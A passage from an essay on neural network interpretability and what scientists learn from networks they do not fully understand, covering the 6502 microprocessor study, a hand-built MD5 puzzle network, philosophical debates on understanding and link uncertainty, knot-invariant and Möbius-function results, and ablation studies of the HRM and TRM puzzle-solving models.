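Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying architectures, losses and learning rules instead, because people can describe these compactly. That changes the question from how the network works to why training produced it, and may not answer the second question either. *The Opacity of Descent* argues that designers can reason in advance about an architecture or a loss, but can learn what kind of solution gradient descent finds only by examining the trained network.

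### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Researchers who examine a trained network or a brain usually can't check their conclusions against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, nearly unchanged, the Atari game console. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

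Engineers explain such a chip level by level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other parts, such as the unit that does arithmetic. Small stores called registers hold values between steps. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would produce anything like this explanation.

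"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest were necessary for only one or two games. These transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and the games differ in which circuits they need to start, but a researcher who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

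Other methods also found patterns that were real but easy to misread. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted was directly involved in setting that brightness. They also tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they summarized the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some followed the chip's clock and one followed the switch between reading and writing memory. These signals are important to the chip, but they did not reveal how it carries out an instruction.

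The study was a hard test partly because Jonas and Kording only observed the chip starting whole games. They note that they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also thought that someone who already understood binary code, and could control the inputs to one region of the chip, might be able to find an adder there. People who study small networks can choose a single operation as the task and feed in any input. The results are therefore a warning against collecting measurements without a hypothesis, but they don't show that a more targeted study would fail.

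### A puzzle network built by hand

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network with all its weights as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it did. It output 0 for almost any text, such as "vegetable dog". The builders designed it so that solvers could not find a text that gave a different output by working backwards from the output with the gradient methods used in training.

A university student named Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that people had set them by hand. The last two layers were fairly easy to read. They took 16 whole numbers and, for each number v, computed

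ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where x is a target value stored in the biases. The result is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. If v is 3 more than x, for instance, the formula gives 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if every number matches its target. The remaining layers, of which there were more than two thousand, turned the text into those 16 numbers.

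At first, Alex tried to find a matching text without understanding these layers. He rewrote the network as a set of constraints for a solver program and merged redundant units, which reduced about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver never finished. Another kind of solver got down to 20,000 variables and then stopped making progress. He then reasoned that the puzzle's makers probably wanted a computation that nobody could easily reverse, such as a hash function, which scrambles a text into a code of fixed length. The widths of the layers repeated in 32 identical periods, which seemed to fit. He ran several texts through the network, computed common hashes of them separately, and found that the MD5 hashes matched values near the end of the network.

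In Creel's terms, Alex now had functional transparency without structural transparency. He knew which algorithm the network followed, though he had not proved that it always did, and he did not know which units did what. He learned much of this while tracking down an error. The network computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He matched units to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. When he reported the error, he learned that the builders had not intended it, so they had not fully understood their network either.

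Knowing that the algorithm was MD5 did not tell Alex which text would make the network output 1, because MD5 is hard to reverse even for someone who understands every step. The builders had hinted that the answer was two English words, and he found it by trying combinations from a large word list. His best clue to the algorithm had been that people built the network for a purpose. Like Alex, someone studying a trained network can compare its internal values with those of a candidate algorithm, but they can't guess the algorithm from what a designer would have chosen.

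### Whether a network can be a theory

Cognitive scientists faced a related problem when they began to model the mind with networks, an approach called connectionism. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that such networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. In his view, a network that learns to read words aloud is not a theory of reading, even if it makes the same mistakes as people.

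In a conventional simulation, scientists first state a theory and then write a program that follows it, so they know which parts of the program express the theory. When they train a network, they don't know which parts do. If the network reproduces human mistakes, the reason may be the hypothesis they wanted to test, or it may be the number of hidden units or the activation function, which are not part of the hypothesis. NETtalk's designers could show which sounds it grouped together, but they could not state its method for pronouncing "have". Even if they had found the method, they would have needed separate evidence that children use it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan later called this kind of gap in evidence "link uncertainty".

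Mark Seidenberg replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He agreed that scientists can use networks just to implement theories they already have, but argued that connectionism can also supply a small set of general principles that apply to many mental abilities. Goldsmith (1998) recounts that Seidenberg borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which organize the experimental data, and explanatory ones. A network could contribute to an explanatory theory of reading if its behaviour followed from principles that also hold for other abilities.

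In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green asked what these models are if they aren't theories, and why anyone should pay attention to them. Goldsmith replied that Green was looking for what Seidenberg would call a descriptive theory.

Seidenberg's reply gives a reason to study networks, but it treats the general principles, rather than any particular trained network, as the theory. It therefore doesn't refute McCloskey on that point. It also means scientists have to show that the principles, rather than some incidental choice, produce the behaviour. They can find out by changing the design and retraining, without knowing what any hidden unit does.

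## Learning from a network that is not itself understood

Many scientists train neural networks only as a means of learning about something else, such as diseases, molecules or numbers. They can leave open how a network works if that doesn't stop them from answering their questions about their subject. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and about the more basic question of whether anyone can understand something without having an explanation of it.

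### Understanding without explanation

In 2009, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton argued that people can. He identified understanding with the knowledge that explanations give people, such as what caused an event, whether it had to happen and how it was possible. He then argued that people can get this knowledge in other ways. Three of his examples are:

- Someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and sees why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. They can't put it into words, and Lipton thought that nothing they can't put into words is an explanation.
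- Galileo asked what would happen if heavier objects fell faster. Tie a light object to a heavy one. The light one should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy one alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy one, so it should also fall faster. A person who sees the contradiction learns that the speed of falling can't depend on weight, without learning the physical reason.
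- Malloy, the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thought that a spectator who knows only about the deal can understand why Wilson wins, even though the deal didn't cause the knockout.

Strevens (2013) disagrees in *No Understanding without Explanation*. In his view, a person understands why something happens only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it, which takes more than knowing the explanation. A student who knows from a teacher that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how, doesn't understand Kepler's laws. Creationists who think that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may follow their own account perfectly, but they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the account is false.

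Strevens answers each example. The person with the orrery grasps an explanation that they can't express. Galileo's argument relies on the intuition that a rope between two objects makes no difference to how they fall. If that intuition belongs to the correct physical explanation, the listener has grasped part of it. Otherwise, the listener only feels that they understand. The boxing spectator has the wrong explanation.

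He is right about the knockout, but the spectator does know that Wilson would probably have won anyway, which is useful. Strevens separates understanding why something is so from understanding that it is so, and he requires an explanation only for the former. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kinds of knowledge count as understanding. If a network predicts one quantity from another, people learn that the second carries information about the first. Lipton could count this as understanding what is possible, and Strevens as understanding that a relationship exists. Neither kind of understanding requires a mechanistic explanation of the network. It is harder to say whether an unexplained network can help people understand why the relationship exists.

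### Sullivan's argument

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argued in 2022 that it can. Her argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how every part of the model works.
2. They can't do this if they know nothing about the model except its inputs and outputs.
3. Trained neural networks are not opaque to that degree.
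4. Networks that are equally opaque can differ greatly in how much they help people understand.
5. The difference lies in link uncertainty, which is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.
6. Therefore link uncertainty, and not opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with networks.

Sullivan supports the first premise with factorials. A program can compute 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by multiplying 7 by 6!, which it works out in the same way, or by keeping a running product as it counts up from 1. Someone who uses a climate model that contains factorials doesn't need to know which method the program uses.

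Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest free square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed every coin to stay among a large majority of the other kind. The result is the same whether someone uses coins or a computer. But by the second premise, people could not use the model to explain anything if they knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out.

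Schelling's model also shows what Sullivan means by link uncertainty. It gave a "how-possibly" explanation, since it showed that mild preferences could segregate a city without racist institutions. It didn't explain why any real city was segregated, because nobody had evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Researchers found limited evidence of this in the early 1990s, so the model could then help to explain real cities, even though its transparency hadn't changed.

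For the third premise, Sullivan points out that designers know how they trained and tested a network, and can find out indirectly what it relies on. They use attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A saliency map, an attribution method for images, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The calculation is like the one in gradient descent, but it uses slopes for the inputs instead of the weights. With such a map, a designer might discover that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

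The fourth and fifth premises rest on a comparison of three networks that Sullivan considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people. Its designers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, and it predicted new diagnoses more accurately than earlier methods. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that someone will develop the disease. This suggests that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions instead of the causes of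 disease. Sullivan concludes that researchers can use the network to suggest hypotheses, but need more evidence before they can use it to explain why people fall ill.

The last network classified people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it distinguished them with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones. Its link uncertainty is very high, and Sullivan thinks it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

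### Räz and Beisbart's objections

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty matters. They deny that people's ignorance of how networks work is harmless.

They reject the comparison with factorials because everyone knows which function a factorial program computes, whatever its method. Nobody can state in advance which function a good classifier of handwritten digits should compute. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are about 10^236 possible 28-by-28 images, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. Schelling's model is also a poor comparison because he chose its rule himself, whereas a network's rules come from training.

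They also think that saliency maps reveal less than Sullivan suggests. A map applies to one image and describes only the effect of small changes to it, so it may reveal little about how the network treats even a similar image. In 2018, to test whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks' weights or training labels and checked whether the maps changed. Some widely used methods failed these tests.

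They grant that a network can predict accurately, show that something is possible and suggest hypotheses, but their central objection is that none of this amounts to understanding why the phenomenon occurs. To get that understanding from a network, people would have to know why its predictions succeed, because it could be right for the wrong reasons. For instance, Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had given these patients more intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have put them in danger.

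A defender of Sullivan could call this a case of link uncertainty, since the evidence didn't connect the pattern to the danger of the disease. Räz and Beisbart reply that the two problems can't be separated. People can't judge whether a network relies on the right features without knowing which features it uses, and learning this is part of understanding the network.

Sullivan's own example of the dating photographs supports this reply. Her case against the network depends partly on knowing that it picked up on grooming, which researchers could know without tracing how the weights turned a photograph into a guess. Sullivan later wrote that the high-level features a model relies on, and how they connect to the phenomenon, are what matter. Both sides can therefore agree that users need to know something about what a network learned. They still disagree about whether a network that predicts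 well from known features has given its users an explanation.

Sullivan has since refined her view. *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that users should demand more transparency and stronger evidence for the link when mistakes would do more harm. *Do ML models represent their targets?* argues that scientists can treat networks as highly idealized toy models, much as they treat Schelling's model.

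Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models. Schelling began with an assumption and had no data connecting it to a real city. A network learns from data about the phenomenon, so it has an empirical connection to it from the start. Jensen says people don't know what in the world, as opposed to the weights, causes the pattern the network found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". She compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it, as someone might predict tides from past records without knowing about the moon's gravity.

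These examples all involve causes and measurements. Sullivan suggested that models of mathematical relationships may need something other than empirical evidence to connect them to their subject, but left the question open. Proof is the obvious candidate, and mathematicians have used small networks in ways that let us compare the positions.

### A formula for the volume of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Two knots are the same if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. Since the same knot can look different in two drawings, mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that don't depend on the drawing.

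One invariant is the Jones polynomial, a sum of powers of a variable q with integer coefficients. To compute it, a mathematician replaces each crossing in a drawing of the knot with two versions in which the strands no longer cross, and adds up the results with suitable weights. For example, the figure-eight knot has the polynomial q⁻² − q⁻¹ + 1 − q + q².

Hyperbolic volume, a different kind of invariant, measures the space left after removing the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one geometry with constant negative curvature, and its volume is finite. The figure-eight knot has a volume of about 2.03.

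According to an unproved conjecture, a knot's hyperbolic volume can be determined from an infinite family of increasingly complicated polynomials, in which the Jones polynomial comes early. In *Deep Learning the Hyperbolic Volume of a Knot*, Jejjala, Kar and Parrikar (2019) asked whether the Jones polynomial alone is enough to determine the volume. They described each polynomial with 18 numbers and gave them to a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, about 12,000 parameters in total. The data were the polynomials and volumes of 313,209 knots with up to 15 crossings.

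After training on 10% of the knots, the network predicted the volumes of the others with an average error of 2.45%, which its designers report as an accuracy of 97.6%. Training on only 1% of the knots raised the error to 2.8%. A previous method had an error of 4.67%, although it used an invariant that contains more information than the Jones polynomial and is harder to compute. The network needed only about 300 training knots to do better. When its designers trained it on the quarter of the knots with the smallest volumes, it underestimated the volumes of the rest, with an error of 12.8%.

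No method could reach zero error with this input, because different knots can have the same Jones polynomial. The volumes of such knots typically differ by about 3%, so the network was close to the best possible accuracy. Its designers also found that adding layers, changing the activation function or changing the loss made almost no difference. When they repeated the training several times, the largest eigenvalues of the weight tables (numbers that measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs) followed a regular pattern. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) takes this as a sign that the weights encode a stable relationship. These results suggest that the relationship is a feature of the knots and not of one particular network, but they don't show what the relationship is.

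Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, tried to find out. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the output among the units of each layer according to their contributions until it reaches the inputs. With its help, they found that they could replace the whole polynomial with its value at a single point:

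volume ≈ 6.20 × log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94

J is the knot's Jones polynomial, log is the natural logarithm, and e^(3πi/4) is the complex number one unit from zero at an angle of 135 degrees. The bars denote absolute value. On the first 1.7 million hyperbolic knots, this formula has an average error of 2.86%, nearly as low as the network's, and it uses a handful of constants instead of the network's 12,000 parameters.

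The formula doesn't hold for every knot. For the figure-eight knot, J is about 2.41 at this point, so the formula gives a volume of 12.8, more than six times the true value. It can't give less than about 10.9 for any knot, because it adds 6.77 before taking the logarithm. The average error is low because most of the knots in the table have much larger volumes. The minimum is easy to find from the formula, but it would be hard to see in the network's weights.

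Craven and colleagues learned mainly about the data. A single value of the polynomial carries almost all the information about the volume that the network could get from the whole polynomial. They also learned which part of the input mattered most to the network, but not how its hidden units computed a volume. They say they have no complete explanation for why the formula works so well.

The knot result supports Sullivan's claim that people can learn about a phenomenon without a mechanistic explanation of the model. But it shows that link uncertainty isn't always the main obstacle. The network's predictions agreed closely with the volumes of hundreds of thousands of knots, and mathematicians still couldn't explain why the polynomial and the volume are related. Räz and Beisbart's distinction between predicting and explaining fits this case well. Jensen's description of networks as phenomenological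 models does too, except that the missing explanation would be a proof instead of a cause.

### A conjecture about knots that failed, and a theorem

Another project did end in a proof. In 2021, Alex Davies and other AI researchers and mathematicians looked for a connection between the geometry of a knot and its signature. The signature is a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot, much as a soap film has a wire loop as its edge. To find the signature, mathematicians record in a table how loops on this surface link with one another, then subtract the number of negative eigenvalues of the table from the number of positive ones.

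Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants, including the volume. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have given about 25%. To find out which invariants it relied on, they calculated a score for each input:

importance of an input = average over all knots of |slope of the loss with respect to that input|

Three inputs stood out, the longitude λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridian μ, and a network that received only these three did nearly as well. All three describe the boundary left by removing the knot, which is a closed tube. The meridian is a loop that goes once around the tube, and the longitude is a loop that runs along the whole length of the knot. The geometry of the tube is flat, so a complex number can give the length and direction of each loop.

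The mathematicians in the group combined these numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. Geometrically, someone who leaves the meridian at right angles and walks straight returns to it after going along the length of the tube. They have then travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and this multiple is the slope. For example, if λ = 10 and μ = 1 + i, then λ/μ = 5 − 5i and the slope is 5.

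They noticed that the slope is usually close to twice the signature, and conjectured that the difference between the two is never much larger than the volume. More exactly, they conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Large datasets agreed with this, but the conjecture was false. The mathematicians managed to construct knots that violate it. They then proved a weaker statement, that there is a constant c such that

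|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here r is the injectivity radius. Away from the knot, it is roughly half the length of the shortest closed path that can't be shrunk to a point. Halving r makes the allowed difference eight times as large, so the limit is weak for knots with very short paths of this kind. The mathematicians also proved a version in which, once the slope is corrected for certain short paths, the volume alone limits the difference.

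People learned a good deal about knots from this work, and the proof explains why the signature and the slope stay close together. They learned less about the network. They knew which inputs it relied on but not how it combined them, and the theorem doesn't show that the network computed anything like the slope.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that the network's opacity made no difference to the justification of this result. That seems right, because the proof doesn't mention the network, and its validity doesn't depend on where the conjecture came from. The failed conjecture also supports Sullivan's view. It failed because the data didn't represent all knots, and a complete mechanistic explanation of the network would not have supplied the missing ones. The problem was in the link between the sample and the claim about every knot, and the mathematicians solved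 it mathematically.

Unlike the justification, the discovery came from examining the network. The mathematicians got from a table of invariants to the slope by asking which invariants the network's predictions depended on. Räz and Beisbart can fairly cite this as a case where some understanding of the network helped. Their worries about saliency apply less here, because Davies and colleagues averaged over many knots and then checked the result by retraining. The case doesn't fully support Sullivan's view of models. She holds that a model continues to explain once scientists have established its link to the phenomenon, but here the proof provides the whole explanation and nobody needs the network any more.

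The network may not have been needed for the discovery either. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) argues that it played only a small role in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. Davis also objects to the claim that such networks guide intuition, because he thinks they mainly show that many possible conjectures are false and that a few deserve study. If he is right about the knots, the three inputs mattered because of a fairly simple pattern in the data, and knowing more about the network would have added little.

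### Small transformers and the Möbius function

The Möbius function, a basic tool in number theory, depends on the prime factors of a whole number. It is 0 if the square of a prime divides the number. Otherwise it is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, it is 1 for 10 (2 × 5), −1 for 30 (2 × 3 × 5) and 0 for 12 (2 × 2 × 3). No known method computes it much faster than finding the prime factors, which is very slow for large numbers.

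In 2025, the mathematician David Lowry-Duda reported training small transformers to predict this function. He gave them each number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, instead of its digits. The transformers were right about half the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0, the most common value. He also trained transformers on the easier task of identifying squarefree numbers, which are those not divisible by the square of any prime. These were right about 70% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always answering yes.

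These results looked surprising because the remainders don't directly show what the networks had to find out. A remainder of 0 after division by 2 shows that the number is even, but not whether 4 divides it. All 100 remainders together do identify the number, so a network might in principle have found a new way to get from them to the answer. Lowry-Duda trained further models to investigate and arrived at a much simpler explanation. The networks could perform this well by checking whether small primes such as 2 and 3 divide the number.

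To see why, consider even numbers. Half of them are multiples of 4, so the Möbius function is 0 for at least half of them. Counting the squares of other primes brings the share to 59.5%. Among odd numbers the share is only 19%, and the values 1 and −1 are equally common, at 40.5% each. Someone who answers 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd number will therefore be right

(59.5% + 40.5%) / 2 = 50%

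of the time. Answering 0 for odd multiples of 3 as well raises this to 51.5%. For the easier task, answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. These figures follow from known theorems about how common such numbers are.

In this case, people came to understand the network better but learned nothing new about the Möbius function. The simple rule can't tell 1 from −1, which is the hard part of the problem. This favours Räz and Beisbart over Sullivan. Someone who knew only the network's accuracy might have thought it had found a new method. Tests on more numbers would not have corrected them, because the rule works equally well outside the training data, so they would have had to learn what the network relied on. But Lowry-Duda's explanation did not require tracing the weights, so the case gives no reason to think a full mechanistic explanation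 is necessary.

It also leaves partly open how the networks reach their answers. The calculation shows that divisibility by 2 and 3 is enough to match the networks' accuracy, but two methods can have the same accuracy and be right about different numbers. A more direct test would compare the networks' answers with the simple rule's, number by number, since a network that follows the rule should answer 0 for every even number.

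## Explaining success by removing parts of the design

Designers can look for the reasons a network succeeds without studying its weights. In a method called ablation, they leave out part of the design, train the network again and see how much worse it does. Pollack and Blair did something similar when they trained a backgammon network without TD-Gammon's learning rule.

Ablation can also mean silencing part of a network that has already been trained, for instance by setting some hidden values to zero. The results can be very different from those of retraining the network without that part, because training can adjust the other weights to make up for the loss, while silencing leaves them unchanged. Retraining therefore helps explain which parts of the design matter, while silencing helps explain how the trained network works.

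In both cases the measurement is a difference:

effect of a part = score with the part − score without it

If removing a part makes the network perform much worse and everything else stayed the same, the network's success depends on that part. That doesn't mean the part explains how the network works. Someone can know that a car won't start with a dead battery without knowing how its engine turns fuel into motion. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the part may do nothing or another part may do the same job.

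### A network modelled on the brain

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network with 27 million parameters from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented it in June 2025 and credited its success to a two-level design inspired by the brain. They trained separate copies, with about 1,000 examples each, on three kinds of puzzle:

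- Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, of which HRM solved 55%;
- Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, where it solved 74.5%;
- ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids, where it scored 40.3%.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has two attempts to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. HRM attracted attention partly because it beat some much larger language models of the time, such as o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5%. Frontier models have since far surpassed these scores, but it is still unclear why such a small network did so well.

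HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own hidden state. The low-level module (L) updates several times for every update of the high-level module (H):

low ← L(low, high, puzzle), repeated T times
high ← H(high, low), once

In the puzzle experiments, T was 2 and the cycle ran twice, so one pass through the network took six calls: L, L, H, L, L, H. The network then read its answer from the high-level state. Wang and colleagues intended the high-level module to do slow, abstract planning and the low-level module to do fast, detailed computation.

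An outer loop runs this whole process up to 16 times. After each pass, the network scores whether to stop or continue, and any further pass starts from the hidden states that the previous one left. During training, the designers compute the loss and adjust the weights after every pass, which they call deep supervision.

On ARC-AGI, HRM's input is the grid it has to solve and a puzzle identifier, which selects a list of trained numbers, but not the puzzle's example pairs. Training has to link each identifier to the right change, using the example pairs of all the puzzles, including those in the evaluation set. The solutions to the test grids stay hidden during training. HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not part of its training. The designers also make about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping colours. HRM answers every variant, and its two most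 common answers become its two attempts.

Wang and colleagues compared the two modules with the brain of a mouse. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity spreads over:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

The participation ratio is 10 when activity is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 when it lies along a single direction. In the trained network, the ratio was 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level state. In an untrained copy, both ratios were close to 41. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is also higher in areas that process more abstract information.

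Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational. They thought restricting the high-level state could test whether the difference mattered, but that the result would be hard to interpret because the restriction might also disturb training. They had compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1. But by their own description, HRM added both the hierarchy and the mechanism for deciding when to stop to that transformer, so the comparison could not show which of them raised the score.

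### ARC Prize's tests

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, checked HRM's score before testing its parts separately. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, while its designers had claimed 41% on the public ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize would have expected perhaps 10% or less if HRM had merely overfitted the public tasks. So there was a real success to explain, although HRM scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark.

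The first ablation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. With a single pass, the two did equally well.

Even the 5 points may overstate what the hierarchy contributes. HRM's designers had chosen its training settings to suit it, but nobody had tuned the transformer's. When researchers remove a part without retuning, the drop in performance they measure includes the effect of settings that no longer fit. HRM also does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters. Both differences favour HRM, so the conclusion that the hierarchy matters little is fairly safe.

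The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two, which adds a single refinement of the answer, raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Much of this benefit comes from the loop's effect on training rather than from HRM repeatedly improving its answer as it solves a puzzle. ARC Prize found that a network trained with up to 16 passes, then limited to one, still beat a network trained with only one by more than 15 points.

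Another test cut HRM's training set from 960 tasks to just the 400 evaluation tasks among them, and HRM still reached 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns a separate procedure for each evaluation task from that task's own examples, and gains little from practice on other tasks. The test doesn't fully establish this, because training on some of the 400 tasks could still have improved results on others. ARC Prize suggested training on each task separately but did not have time to try it.

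Others also found that the hierarchy mattered little. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, removed the high-level module and doubled the number of layers in the low-level one, and the network did about as well on Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with only one hidden state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. In December 2025, *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reported that several analyses had found that HRM's gains may come largely from repeating a computation rather than from the hierarchy.

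### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, objected that the biological arguments and the lack of an ablation table made it hard to tell which parts of HRM helped. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced it in October 2025 with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single network of two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters. It keeps two hidden states, but she describes them without any hierarchy. One, y, is the current answer in coded form. The other, z, holds the intermediate reasoning. With x for the puzzle and f for the network, a cycle is

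z ← f(x + y + z), six times
y ← f(y + z), once

The same weights perform both updates, which differ in whether x is present. Each pass has three cycles, or 21 calls, and there are up to 16 passes, as in HRM.

TRM also drops a shortcut that HRM uses in training. To find how each weight affected the loss, gradient descent should work backwards through every call of the network, but this takes a lot of memory, so HRM goes back only through the last call of each module. Wang and colleagues justified this by assuming that the hidden states have nearly reached a fixed point, where further updates leave them unchanged. Near a fixed point, one step back can approximate many. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM makes only four calls before it applies the shortcut, and that the states were still changing in its designers' own plots. TRM instead works backwards through all seven calls of the last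 cycle.

TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with HRM's 55.0%. To see where the gain came from, Jolicoeur-Martineau undid one change at a time and retrained:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% | |
| HRM's more expensive method of learning when to stop | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Separate networks for the two updates | 82.4% | 5.0 |
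| No running average of the weights over training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| Attention between cells, in place of a simpler layer | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| As few repetitions as HRM | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% | 30.9 |

The losses in the last column add up to 79 points, but the whole gap between TRM and HRM is 32.4, so they can't be read as each change's share of the improvement. If the effects were independent, undoing all seven changes would leave a network that solves about 8% of the puzzles. HRM, which is roughly that network, solves 55%. The changes must interact, so that undoing one does less harm when others are already undone. Measuring every interaction would require training a network for each of the 128 combinations. At up to 36 hours a run, that could take about six months on the single graphics processor Jolicoeur-Martineau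 used for Sudoku.

The effects also depend on the task. Replacing attention with a simpler layer raised accuracy by 12.7 points on Sudoku but reduced it from 85.3% to zero on Maze-Hard. Attention therefore hurts this design on small grids with little training data, but not on the mazes.

A fairer comparison sends the puzzle through the same number of layers per pass in both designs. TRM still led by 17 to 27 points at every depth that Jolicoeur-Martineau could test for both. But HRM's score rose from 55.0% to 61.6% with more repetitions, so part of the original gap came from HRM's settings rather than its design.

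Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested the number of hidden states. With a single state, accuracy fell to 71.9%, and splitting z into six states reduced it to 77.6%. She proposed that a network needs to store both its current answer and how it reached it, and that with one state the answer has to take up space needed for reasoning. This explanation goes beyond the ablation, which shows only that the design was less accurate with one state.

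She had a detailed account of which parts TRM's success depended on, but was more cautious about explaining the most important one, the loop. Adding layers made TRM worse, while repeating a small network made it better. She did not know why repetition helps so much more than using a larger, deeper network. She suspected that repetition reduces overfitting, but wrote that "we have no theory to back this".

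### What happens during the loop

Wang and colleagues decoded the intermediate answers HRM produces as its loop runs. They thought that on Sudoku these answers resembled a search that tries a possibility and backs up when it fails, but they left open which algorithm the network follows.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave HRM very easy Sudokus, some with only one empty cell. HRM sometimes filled that cell wrongly, and sometimes found the right answer and then moved away from it. It kept the right answer on only about 75% of these easy puzzles. The fixed-point assumption, which requires the network to stay at a solution once it gets there, therefore held on the hard test puzzles but not in general.

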